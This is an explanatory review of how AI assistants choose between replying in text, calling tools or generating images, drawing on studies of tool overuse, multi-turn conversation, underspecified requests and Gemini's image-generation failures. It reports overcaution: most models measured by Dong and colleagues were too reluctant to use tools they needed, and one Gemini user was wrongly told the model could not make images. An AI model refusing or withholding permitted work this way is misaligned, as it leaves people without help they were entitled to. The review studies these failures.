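With no particular instructions, the models called tools far too often. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models to use tools "only if necessary" changed almost nothing. Telling them that tools were expensive reduced the calls but also removed many that the models needed. For one small Qwen model, each call removed on hard tasks lowered accuracy about two and a half times as much as each call removed on easy ones. The larger Llama model was an exception and lost almost no accuracy.

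The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal activity just before it replied, whether it would fail the task without a tool. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. The models' internal activity evidently contained information about whether they needed a tool, but the models were not using it when they decided whether to call one. When the researchers used the classifier to start each reply with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question", the models made 38% fewer tool calls and lost only 1.7% in accuracy.

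A model may contain a clear signal about whether it can multiply two large numbers unaided, because that is a fact about the model. It doesn't follow that the model also contains a clear signal about whether a parent wants a picture, because that depends on the parent, whose message may not include the information.

#### Judging badly and being too reluctant

A single accuracy score can't show whether a model fails to recognise when a tool is needed, or recognises it but calls tools too rarely or too often. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two problems with signal-detection theory, a method for studying how observers pick out signals from noise. On the When2Call benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but gemma rarely called a tool even when it should have, while Phi called one for most questions,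 including many that didn't need one.

The theory uses two measures. *Sensitivity* is how well a model distinguishes cases that call for action from those that don't, and the *criterion* is how much evidence it requires before acting. With *H* as the share of cases where the model rightly acts and *FA* as the share where it wrongly acts,

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*)],

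where *d*′ is the sensitivity, *c* is the criterion, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A positive *c* means that the model is reluctant to act.

For the invented image assistant, *H* is 0.95 and *FA* is 0.02, which gives a *d*′ of about 3.7 and a *c* of about 0.2. The assistant is therefore already slightly biased against drawing, even though 29% of its images are unwanted. Suppose the developer increases this bias, without improving the assistant's ability to tell the requests apart, until it wrongly draws for only 0.5% of the other requests. Unwanted images fall to about 10% of the total, but the assistant now draws for only 87% of the people who want a picture. Out of 500 such people, 65 don't get one, up from 25. Only improving the assistant's ability to tell the requests apart would reduce both kinds of error.

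Dong and colleagues tested 44 open models with questions about physical tools, such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. Within a family of models, larger ones generally had better sensitivity, but the criterion was much less predictable. Of two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, one was biased toward using tools and the other against it.

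Dong and colleagues could measure the criterion well for 21 models, and 18 of those were too reluctant. This seems to contradict Sun and colleagues, who found that models overuse tools, but the tests were quite different. Dong and colleagues asked for a yes or no about a humidifier, while Sun and colleagues gave models working software tools and counted the calls. Dong and colleagues also found that a model's criterion on their questions did not consistently predict its criterion on other benchmarks. So a developer who wants to know whether an assistant draws too readily will have to test it on requests for pictures, in roughly the proportion that its users send them.

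### Published rules about when to act

A developer can also write the trigger rule into the system prompt. Companies seldom publish these prompts, but Anthropic publishes current and past versions for Claude's consumer apps, as Willison (2026) noted with approval. It does not publish the prompts for Claude Code, its programming tool, or Cowork, its desktop agent for office work.

The prompt dated 9 November 2026 in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) instructs Claude to use lists "when asked to or when the content is multifaceted enough that they help" and to try to answer an ambiguous query before asking for clarification. It has no rule about when to create a file or a picture. Such rules may be in the tool descriptions. Willison pointed out that these are missing from the published prompts and are arguably more important than the prompts for understanding what the chat app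 can do.

A copy of Grok 4's system prompt, posted by Willison in July 2025 under the username simonw (2025) and not taken from xAI's website, contains an explicit rule about images. If the user seemed to want an image, Grok was to "ask for confirmation, instead of directly generating one". This would prevent most unwanted images, but users who had clearly asked for an image would also have to confirm. In xAI's current developer guide, the model instead decides when to call the image tool.

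Anthropic also publishes sample rules for developers to put in their own system prompts. One makes Claude more active: "By default, implement changes rather than only suggesting them." Another makes it more cautious: "Do not jump into implementation or change files unless clearly instructed". If a user asked "Can the date on this poster be bigger?", Claude would probably enlarge the date under the first rule and explain how to enlarge it under the second.

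An instruction that works well for one model can work badly for the next. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models did, so prompts that developers wrote because a model called tools too rarely may now make it call them too often. Anthropic recommends milder wording, such as "Use this tool when..." instead of "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when...".

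Anthropic names "If in doubt, use [tool]" as a cause of overtriggering, and the arithmetic above helps explain why. When only a few requests call for a picture, the model has many more chances to be wrongly in doubt about the others. Anthropic recommends stating a condition instead, such as using a tool when it would improve Claude's understanding of the problem. For an image tool, the equivalent might be "Use this tool when the user asks for a picture or needs a finished visual design".

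The warning names two models, and Anthropic has released several others since. The company advises developers to retest any advice about one model before applying it to another, and its notes on later releases list further changes in when Claude calls tools. An app's users may therefore get more or fewer pictures after a model update, even though neither they nor the developer changed any wording.

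## How a model that generates both text and images chooses between them

A model with native image generation can make a picture without a tool call, but something still has to trigger it. Companies publish little about how this trigger works in their commercial models, so the clearest accounts are of research models.

### How one model produces words and pictures

*Transfusion* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a design from Meta that trains a single network on sequences containing both text and images. Each image enters the sequence as a row of *patches*, which are lists of numbers that each represent a small square of the image. A beginning-of-image token and an end-of-image token mark where the patches start and stop. For text, the network learns to predict the next token. For images, it learns *diffusion*, which means estimating the random noise in an image so that software can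 remove it.

The trained model produces a mixed reply as follows:

1. The model writes text one token at a time, like any language model. The tokens available at each step include the beginning-of-image token.
2. If the software picks that token, it stops generating text and adds a block of patches filled with random noise. The number of patches depends on the size of the picture.
3. The model estimates the noise, and the software removes some of it and repeats the process until a clean picture remains. The model can use the conversation so far and every patch of the picture at once.
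4. The software adds the end-of-image token and returns to text, so the model can write a caption or start another picture.

In step 3, Chameleon, another Meta model from 2024, instead represents a picture as tokens from a fixed set and predicts them the same way it predicts words. Zhou and colleagues found that their own method made better pictures with the same amount of computing.

### The choice as a prediction

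In this design, no separate part of the system decides between text and a picture. The beginning-of-image token has a probability at every step, just as each word does. Let *b*ᵢ be the probability that a reply starts a picture at step *i*, given that it has not started one already. The probability that a reply of *n* tokens contains no picture is then

(1 − *b*₁)(1 − *b*₂)…(1 − *b*ₙ).

These probabilities depend heavily on what the model has already written. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of replies to "A poster for our school bake sale on Saturday" open with "Here's your poster:" and the other 40% open with suggested wording. If a picture follows the first opening 95% of the time and the second 5% of the time, the request produces a picture in 59% of attempts, and the opening words nearly always determine whether it does. Gemini does sometimes announce a picture before making it. A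 sample reply in Google's *Generate images with Gemini* begins "I will generate an image of the Eiffel Tower at night".

Software usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same request can produce a picture on one attempt and text on the next.

The probabilities also depend on the training data. The sample prompts that Zhou and colleagues published are mostly bare captions, such as "A corgi." The bake-sale message looks like a caption, so a model trained mainly on captioned pictures would probably draw it, while one trained mainly on chats would probably answer in text. The Transfusion tests don't show how well the model chooses between text and images, because each test called for one or the other and scored the quality of the result.

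A more recent research model, ILLUME-X, learns when to start an image the same way it learns words. In *Illuminating Unified Multimodal Model for Free-form Interleaved Text-Image Generation*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the model to give a high probability to whatever came next in each example, whether that was text or the token that marks the beginning of an image. In some examples they hid the text of the request, or everything before the image, which is a standard way to make images follow prompts more closely. They did not train the model on text or special tokens in those examples, which seems sensible because it would otherwise have practised choosing a medium without seeing the request.

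### Models that draw natively but don't choose

A model that can generate both text and images may not choose between them itself. Wang and colleagues note that existing models of this kind typically produce only one medium, which someone has specified in advance.

BAGEL, an open model with 14 billion parameters, has a mode in which it first writes some reasoning about the picture, and then the surrounding software ends the text and starts the image. Chen, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training*, taught BAGEL to produce the image-start token itself. They had BAGEL generate roughly 100 samples for each of about 3,500 prompts. Every training example consisted of a prompt, some reasoning, the image-start token and a picture.

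On a test of whether pictures match their prompts, it made no measurable difference whether the model or the software started the picture. This is unsurprising, because the switch came at the same point either way. Every training example contained a picture, so BAGEL could not have learned from them when to leave one out. It learned to start a picture after its reasoning, which is much easier than recognising that a parent only wants wording.

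The retrained BAGEL generates images from its reasoning, not the original prompt. If the reasoning leaves out "Saturday", the poster probably will too. A text model that rewrites a request for a separate image model can lose details in the same way, so using one model for both text and images does not necessarily remove that problem.

### How much Google explains about Gemini

Google's developer guide *Nano Banana image generation* calls Gemini's native image generation "Nano Banana". It explains how to request text, images or both, but not how the model chooses when it may return either. In a December 2023 technical report, Google wrote that the first Gemini models could output images as tokens from a fixed set, much as Chameleon does. The guide does not specify whether the current image models still work that way, whether a special token starts an image, or which training examples taught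 the models when to produce one.

Google lists how many tokens each picture uses, but the figures are weak evidence of how the model is designed. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, a square picture uses 747 tokens at 512 pixels across, 1,120 at 1,024, 1,680 at 2,048 and 2,520 at 4,096. Each step quadruples the pixel count but raises the token count by only about 50%, so the token count may have more to do with pricing than with how the model builds the picture.

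Gemini's consumer app may also work differently from the programming interface. Users in the forum thread *JSON Leakage When Generating Text + Image in Same Response* saw the raw text of an image tool call in the app, which suggests that the app sends at least some requests to a separate image generator.

### Google's warnings and remedies

Google does document what can go wrong. Its most recent list is in Google's *Generate & edit images using Gemini Nano Banana*, which covers models up to Nano Banana 2.1:

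| What may happen | What Google suggests |
|---|---|
| The model writes text and makes no image, especially if the prompt is ambiguous | Ask for images explicitly, for example with "generate an image", "provide images as you go along" or "update the image" |
| The model produces text as an image | Ask for text explicitly, for example with "generate narrative text along with illustrations" |
| The model stops partway through | Try again or try a different prompt |
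| The model replies that it can't create unsafe images | No remedy given |

The warning in this list is slightly stronger than the one on Google's older limitations page, where Google warned that the model might write only text "if the prompt is ambiguous". In the newer list, Google writes "especially if", which implies that a clear prompt can fail too, and adds that "Image generation may not always trigger." Developers could easily miss this, because the main Nano Banana guide, which covers the same models, doesn't include text-only replies in its own list of limitations.

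Google's *Gemini image generation best practices* recommends using phrases such as "create an image of" because the model might otherwise respond with text. If Gemini works anything like Transfusion, these phrases help by making the model more likely to start an image. Google publishes no figures for how much they help.

One of Google's sample prompts asks for both text and an image. The user supplies a photograph of a furnished room and writes, "What other color sofas would work in my space? Can you update the image?" The first question alone could get a written list of colours, but the second makes it clear that the user also wants a picture.

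A parent who asks for an illustrated letter to the bake-sale volunteers may get a picture of the letter, with no text to paste into an email. For a poster, where the words belong in the picture, Google suggests generating the text first and then asking for an image that contains it. The parent could write "Write the wording for a bake-sale poster", correct the reply, and then write "Generate an image of a poster with this wording". Each message also makes the output type clear.

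Writing before drawing does not always help, however. Chen and colleagues found that BAGEL rendered text in pictures better when it drew without reasoning first. This doesn't necessarily contradict Google's advice, since BAGEL was reasoning about the picture in general, while Google recommends settling the exact words.

### Why permitting images does not guarantee one

Developers who use Gemini can set which media a reply may contain. The setting is called `response_modalities` in one of Google's programming interfaces and `response_format` in another. By default, the image models may return both text and images, but a developer can restrict them to images.

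When both text and images are allowed, the model chooses between them. In a design like Transfusion, the model could generate the beginning-of-image token at any step, but it might still give that token a low probability. If a developer lists both text and images in the setting, nothing changes, because that is already the default.

Restricting the output to images is stronger, but it doesn't guarantee a picture either. One of Google's code samples restricts the output to images and includes the error message "No images were generated." The programmer may have added the message as a routine precaution, since a safety filter might block the picture. A test by APIYI, which resells access to AI models, provides more direct evidence. In September 2026, the company repeatedly sent Gemini 3.1 Flash Image a shoe-design request with three reference pictures and the output restricted to images. The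 prompt also asked for some writing, such as a design proposal. About 21% of the attempts returned no image.

According to APIYI, the failures occurred because the model sometimes tried to write the proposal first, and the setting prevented it from returning any text. The company recommends adding "output the image only" to the prompt. When APIYI blurred some readable lettering in the reference pictures, none of 36 attempts failed. That would be very unlikely if the failure rate were still 21%, so the lettering probably made the model more likely to write. However, this was a single request tested by a vendor, so the 21% is not an estimate of the failure rate for image requests in general.

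APIYI also recommends retrying once or twice. If each attempt were independent, two retries would cut the failure rate from 21% to under 1%. But the company reports that failures often came several in a row, so retrying may help less than that.

The setting also affects what the parent sees when the model makes no picture. If the app permits both media, the parent sees a paragraph of text and can tell that the model misunderstood. If the app permits only images, the parent may see nothing. APIYI suggests that developers resend a failed request without the restriction and read the model's reply. A proposal or analysis means that the prompt was unclear, while a refusal points to a safety rule.

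#### The code for a missing image

Gemini's reply should carry the code NO_IMAGE when, in Google's words, the model "was expected to generate an image, but none was generated." Unlike the codes for blocked images, NO_IMAGE doesn't give a cause, so a developer may have to guess.

A program can crash if it doesn't expect the code NO_IMAGE in a model's reply. In *'NoneType' object has no attribute 'parts'*, Ankan posted the log of a program that was supposed to turn a generated picture into a video. Google's server reported that the request had succeeded, but the reply contained NO_IMAGE, which the developer's copy of Google's software did not recognise. The program then failed because it tried to read content that wasn't there. Someone replied that the cause might have been a safety filter but could equally have been an unclear prompt.

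A reply may also lack a picture without including an error code. In *Complex prompt (possible cause) leading to no image with Nano Banana Pro*, a developer received no image data and the code STOP, which marks a normal finish but can also accompany a written safety refusal. It isn't clear from the log whether the model refused in this case. The safest approach is for the app to check whether the reply contains an image, whatever the code, and to tell the parent if it doesn't.

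### What developers and users report

Google's developer forum contains many complaints about missing pictures. In *Image generation API hits sometimes return text only*, a developer using Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2 estimated that "maybe 50%" of calls returned only text, with no error message. This is one person's rough estimate for a particular set of requests, and people whose pictures arrive normally have no reason to post. The report shows that the problem can be serious for one developer, but it doesn't show how common the problem is.

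Another complaint closely resembles the bake-sale message. In *Using Gemini Nano Banana AI to generate an image*, a user selected image mode, typed "Create a promotional DM" and added the date, time and schedule of an event. "DM" can mean a direct message, which is text, or direct mail, such as a flyer, so text may have been a reasonable response. But the model replied that it was only a text model and couldn't generate images. That was false for the mode the user had selected, so the cause may have been a fault in the app rather than the wording.

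Asking again does not always work. A user in *Gemini 2.0 Flash (Image Generation) Experimental stopped generating images* got a written description, asked for an image instead of text, and got text again. Another participant recommended starting a new chat, because the failed replies stay in the context and keep influencing the model. This is plausible if the model chooses the medium by prediction, since a conversation full of text makes more text likely. A later reply said that the solution didn't work. Other users have the opposite problem and get a picture redrawn when they only asked a question about it.

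### Why a description is a poor substitute for the picture

A parent who wants a poster but gets a description has nothing to put up, and the description may not accurately reflect what the model would have drawn. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT-5 only the titles of nine well-known films and asked it to draw their posters from memory and, separately, to describe them in writing. Another model, Claude Opus 4.1, listed requirements for each poster and graded the results, which the researchers checked by hand.

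The descriptions failed 45% of the requirements on average, and the pictures failed about 6%. For the second Harry Potter film, the description gave Harry a wand instead of the sword he holds on the real poster. About three-quarters of the errors in the descriptions were wrong or invented details rather than omissions, even though the researchers had told the model to put accuracy ahead of completeness.

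The size of the gap depends partly on how the researchers built the lists. When they found a major invention in either medium, such as a character who isn't on the poster, they added a requirement that it be absent. All the major inventions they found in the final grading were in the descriptions, so these items counted almost entirely against the text. But they don't explain the whole gap, because smaller mistakes were also about five times as common in the descriptions.

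The researchers could not inspect ChatGPT-5 to check whether one model wrote the descriptions and another drew the posters, which would make the result less surprising. They therefore ran controlled tests on two open models that generate both text and images, Janus-Pro and Harmon. They trained each model to draw 600 invented people from their names alone. The models drew the right hair, eyes and accessories most of the time, but learning to draw these features evidently did not teach the models to describe them. When asked about the same features in words, they were only about a third as accurate and barely beat random guessing, even though the questions were multiple choice, which should have been easier than writing a description.

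The 45% figure applies most directly to pictures that already exist. If the parent wanted a poster modelled on a famous film poster, a written description from memory could get the layout or the characters wrong where a drawing might get them right. The bake-sale poster doesn't exist yet, so a description of it can't be wrong in the same way. It might be good design advice, but it isn't a reliable preview of what the model would draw. If the model can draw, asking explicitly for the picture is a better way to find out than asking for a more detailed description.

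## How well models guess what a request leaves out

If the parent doesn't explicitly ask for a picture, the result depends on how well the assistant guesses. Researchers have measured how well models fill gaps in requests, but most of those gaps concern a text's content or layout. The results are therefore better evidence of how well models guess in general than of how well they choose between wording and a picture.

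### What people leave out

In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024), Herlihy, Neville and colleagues examined 600 English requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A language model rated more than 23% of the requests as critically underspecified, meaning that a good reply would be difficult without some missing fact. One of these was "Suggest me places near 72nd St where I can park my car", which doesn't name the city.

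Many OpenAssistant users had experience with prompting, so Herlihy and colleagues suspected that novices leave out more. Their figure covers missing information of every kind, so it doesn't show how often people leave out the output type.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* studied three junior academics who put questions from their own work to a deep research agent over two weeks. They rewrote and resubmitted each question until they were satisfied with the answer. For 176 of 203 questions, the last version contained information missing from the first. Of those 176, 45% added limits on the question's scope, such as a period or place, 37% added a precise technical term, and 33% added preferences, which include criteria for judging the options, requests for comparisons, and the presentation format. Some questions fell into more than one group.

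The last group covers more than format, so the share of people who added a format was probably well below 33%. The sample also includes only questions whose first answer was unsatisfactory, so it shows what people had left out when the agent guessed badly but can't be used to estimate how often that happened.

### How often the default is right

A gap in a prompt matters more for developers than for someone making a single request, because a developer's prompt has to work for many users. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied prompts for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each task from published prompts, a language model's suggestions and mistakes in models' outputs. They kept only requirements that at least one of three human annotators considered important.

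Each test prompt stated only 10 of the 20 requirements. The selection varied, so the researchers could compare how often a model met a requirement with and without being told about it. Scripts and a language model checked the outputs, and the language model's judgments matched those of human checkers 95.6% of the time.

GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama-3.3-70B met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often, on average, when the prompt omitted it. Even so, in 41.1% of cases they met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for format requirements, such as starting with a high-level summary or avoiding special characters, but 22.9% for requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning travellers about the weather.

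Some of these guesses are just default behavior that many developers like. A model that always starts with a summary, probably because its training encouraged it, does so regardless of what a particular developer wants. A developer who wanted no summary would find the same model wrong nearly every time. The 70.7% therefore mostly measures how well models' defaults match common preferences. Chat text is a good default output type for the same reason, but it is the wrong output for a parent who wants a picture.

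These habits are also less stable than responses to explicit instructions. When the researchers changed which other requirements a prompt stated, success on an omitted requirement varied more than twice as much as success on a stated one. They also compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3, and found that after an update, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost double the share for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim. Ease of skimming is a matter of format, where models' defaults are usually best, so an update can remove a habit even in that area.

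In this test, o3-mini reliably met 44.7% of unstated requirements. The other two models' results suggest that an average model would meet somewhat fewer. All three models are now old, and stronger ones may guess better.

### Why stating every requirement doesn't always help

If a developer states every requirement so that the model doesn't have to guess, the model may miss some of them. Yang and colleagues found that models met 98.7% of requirements when a prompt stated only one. When a prompt stated 19, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B. At those rates, GPT-4o would miss about three of the 19 requirements in a typical reply, and Llama would miss about four.

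Some requirements conflicted. For instance, making a product description easy to skim could clash with other formatting rules. But models also failed to meet requirements that had no obvious conflict with the rest. GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples fell by 81.3% when the prompt contained many other instructions. The researchers attribute such failures to models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once.

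A program that searched for the best subset of requirements to state was more successful. It improved Llama's average performance by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. The program dropped 77% of the format requirements, compared with about 53% of all requirements, which fits the finding that models often meet format requirements without being told. However, an unstated requirement is more likely to fail after the next model update, and this experiment didn't measure that risk.

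This is much less of a concern for the parent asking for a bake-sale poster. Adding the short instruction "as an image" to a one-line request is unlikely to make the model overlook anything else in it.

### Sound answers to the wrong question

A reply can be accurate and still miss what the user wanted. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* tests for this by taking complete questions from three benchmarks and removing the scope, the technical terms, the preferences, or all three. Three agents answered both versions, and another model graded every answer against the complete question. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a dagger marks a statistically significant drop when only the preferences were removed.

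| Benchmark | Agent | Complete question | Preferences removed | Everything removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | 0.791 | 0.694 | 0.294 |
| ResearchQA | GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.610 | 0.496† | 0.215 |
| ResearchQA | Tongyi | 0.840 | 0.763† | 0.334 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.308 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.524 | 0.495 | 0.377 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | Tongyi | 0.438 | 0.414 | 0.207 |
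| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 0.457 | 0.441† | 0.258 |
| DeepResearch Bench | GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.391 | 0.387 | 0.214 |
| DeepResearch Bench | Tongyi | 0.431 | 0.423† | 0.259 |

Removing everything cut scores by 26% to 65%. Removing only the preferences usually made little difference, though the loss was statistically significant in four of the nine comparisons. Few questions stated a preference (27 of 500 on ResearchQA), so the columns are only roughly comparable. The significance tests compared matched questions.

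The study doesn't show how much format matters, because it removed all preferences together and graded mostly on whether an answer covered the right content. An agent that wrote ten pages of prose for someone who wanted a one-page table could lose very little of its score.

Readers could not tell from the agents' citations that an answer had missed the point. With everything removed, the share of DR Tulu's cited documents that supported its claims went from 50.5% to 50.9%, and GPT-5.4's from 70.9% to 68.8%. Neither change was significant. One complete question asked about using an inhaled drug to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Similarly, a parent who gets flawless wording for a poster can't tell from its quality whether the assistant considered making a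 picture.

The agents seldom showed that they had noticed a gap. The table gives the range across the three benchmarks.

| Agent | What the question lacked | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | Preferences | 0% | 11–38% | 62–89% |
| DR Tulu | Everything | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | Preferences | 0–2% | 9–37% | 62–91% |
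| GPT-5.4 with tools | Everything | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi | Preferences | 0% | 4–14% | 86–96% |
| Tongyi | Everything | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

When only a preference is missing, it is often reasonable for the agent to go ahead without asking, because it can still write a useful report. This is harder to defend when the question is also missing its scope and technical terms.

Stating an assumption did not improve the answers. In three of the four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers that showed no awareness of a gap. This may be because the agents noticed the gaps that were hardest to fill. The scores also don't account for the user's chance to correct a wrong assumption.

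### Why training may favour guessing

Herlihy and colleagues found the same preference for answering in GPT-4, which mostly replied directly even to critically underspecified requests. They suggest the cause is a common training method in which developers train a model to produce the kind of replies that people rate highly.

The raters usually judge one reply at a time, so their ratings leave out any benefit that comes later. Suppose an assistant would choose the right output for the bake-sale message six times out of ten. A rater who sees only the first reply may like the guess six times out of ten but dislike a clarifying question every time, because the question doesn't include a poster. Over two messages the question could do better, since the parent would answer it and then get the right output. The rater also usually didn't write the request, so they may approve of good wording without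 knowing that the parent wanted an image.

This explanation is plausible, but Herlihy and colleagues did not test it by training two otherwise identical models, one on single replies and the other on whole conversations. Models also ask for clarification more readily in some settings. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), assistants searched documents to answer questions that a simulated user revealed gradually. In one set of tests, 40.7% of their replies were requests for clarification and 44.2% were attempts to answer. One conversation began with a request for the population of an unnamed city. A missing city name is much easier to notice than a missing output type, because the question can't be answered without the name.

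### Whether another message repairs a wrong guess

A wrong guess matters less if the user can fix it with one more message. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, give reasons to doubt that this always works. They split complete instructions into pieces and had a language model play a user who revealed at most one piece per message. One mathematics problem began "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later messages gave the number of snowballs Jay makes in an hour, the number he needs and how fast they melt.

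Researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, mathematics and summarizing documents. Scores were 39% lower on average when models received an instruction one piece at a time than when they received it all at once. Rewording the instruction into pieces does not explain the drop, because models kept about 95% of their original performance when they received the same pieces together in a bulleted list.

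Much of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and compared the 90th-percentile score with the 10th-percentile score. When the instruction was split across messages, the higher score fell by 16%, but the gap between the two more than doubled. Models often attempted a full answer too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on that answer after the user supplied the missing facts. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into two messages was enough to cause the problem.

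#### Newer models

Newer models do better on some tasks. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test with recent models and found an average accuracy loss of 33%, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), extra training raised a small Llama model's accuracy on split instructions from 44.7% to 71.7%.

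*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 414 tasks adapted from Laban's. The average score fell from 91.7% with one message to 55.4% with several. The table shows four of the newest models, with the one-message score first.

| Model | Programming | Mathematics | Database queries | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% → 93% | 95% → 77% | 94% → 43% | 87% → 41% |
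| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% → 88% | 95% → 65% | 94% → 42% | 95% → 51% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% → 99% | 97% → 73% | 99% → 42% | 98% → 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98% → 95% | 98% → 56% | 93% → 36% | 94% → 38% |

Programming scores barely fell, but the database results look odd. Five of the eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and the much smaller Gemma 4 26B, scored 42% or 43% on the split database tasks. Models of such different strength would be unlikely to score so similarly unless something about the test prevented them from solving most of the remaining tasks.

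A separate experiment supports that suspicion. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, simulated users who revealed facts, revised details and switched tasks over as many as seven messages. On database queries, GPT-5.5 fell from 80% to 71% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 75% to 72%. On repairing real software, GPT-5.5 fell from 86% to 80% and Gemini from 86% to 84%. GPT-5.5 fell further on mathematics, from 99% to 80.5%. Spreading a request over several messages can therefore lower a strong model's score slightly or severely, depending on the task and probably on the design of the test.

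#### Corrections and leftovers

When a user corrects a wrong guess, the rejected version stays in the conversation, so the model must disregard it as well as take in the correction. Chen and colleagues tested this by having a simulated user propose a change, such as buying two bags instead of four, and then accept or reject it. Average accuracy was 55.4% with no proposal, 49.9% when the user accepted the change and 47.4% when the user rejected it.

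The effect appeared even within a single message. Models got 90.9% of the changed tasks right when the message stated only the new requirement, but 85.1% when it stated the old requirement, proposed the new one and accepted it. In conversations, about 60% of the new errors caused by a rejected proposal contained the rejected detail, while about 31% of new errors after an accepted change contained the old detail. If the same happens with output types, "I don't want text, I want a picture" could be slightly riskier than "Draw the poster", because it mentions text again.

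A correction can also damage parts of the output that were already right. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models wrote programs while the requirements grew over eight messages. In 40% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model, the program lost some behaviour that had worked earlier, and later messages rarely restored it. A parent who asks for a poster to be redone as a PDF should therefore check that the date and prices are still correct.

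#### When to start a new chat

Laban and colleagues recommend starting a new conversation and putting everything in the first message. In their tests, GPT-4o scored 59.1% when the instruction arrived in pieces. A final message that repeated all the pieces raised the score to 76.6%, but the model scored 90.9% when it received the same pieces together in the first message of a new conversation. The earlier conversation evidently still interfered after the user had restated everything.

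A model's earlier replies can make its later answers worse. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, took finished conversations, replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it answer again. Replacing all of the earlier replies improved scores by only 0.027 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also selected 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. At least one replacement improved the result in 63.7% of these conversations, though most individual replacements changed nothing.

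Trying about six replacements per conversation gives several chances for a lucky improvement, but in a check with one model, the replacements helped more than generating the answers again. The small average gain suggests that removing bad replies is not enough while the user's requirements are still scattered over many messages. A new chat with one complete request leaves out the bad replies and puts the requirements in one place.

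These experiments used only text, so none tested a switch from text to an image. That switch may be easier than adding a condition to a mathematics problem, because the model can make the image without merging it into its earlier answer. Laban and colleagues found no meaningful loss in a translation task where each message added sentences that the model could translate mostly separately. But the Gemini user who asked for an image after receiving a description got text again. If one clear correction fails, the parent can copy any wording worth keeping into a new chat and ask for a poster image that uses it.

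## What changes when the output type is stated

A parent who asks for "a poster image" has stated the output type, so the assistant doesn't have to guess it. Stating the type in the prompt is the weakest method. A developer can also use an output setting that forces a tool call, or constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break a required format.

| Way of stating the type | Who can use it | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
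|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the prompt | Anyone | Nothing, though the right type becomes more likely | Whether the model complies |
| A setting that forces a tool | Developers, and users if the app has a control for it | A call to the tool | Whether the tool succeeds, and whether the result is what the user had in mind |
| Constrained decoding | Developers | Text that fits the format, if the software supports all of the format's rules and the reply finishes | Whether the contents are true, complete or useful |

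The stronger methods also cover fewer output types than a written instruction, which can describe any type. Constrained decoding only applies to text, and a forced tool call only works if the assistant has a tool for the output the user wants.

### What clear wording does

OpenAI and Google advise users to write "draw" or "generate an image" when they want an image, but publish this advice without measurements. Researchers have measured the effect of clear wording on text tasks.

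*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts that barely describe a task with prompts that explain it and list the allowed answers. The researchers tested five open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, each in a basic version and one trained to follow instructions. The models sorted text by sentiment, news topic or emotion, and answered four sets of multiple-choice questions. For each task, the researchers wrote or collected ten minimal prompts and ten instruction prompts. One minimal prompt was a film review followed by "All in all, the film was", for the model to continue. An instruction prompt for the same review began "Determine sentiment of the sentence using following options: negative; positive."

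On the multiple-choice questions, both minimal and instruction prompts included the answer options, but instruction prompts also described the task and the required form of the answer, with wording such as "Respond only with the letter corresponding to the correct choice." Accuracy varied by 20–30% between minimal prompts but by only 2–3% between instruction prompts. Average accuracy was only about 3% higher with instruction prompts, so the main benefit of clear wording was that results depended less on the exact phrasing.

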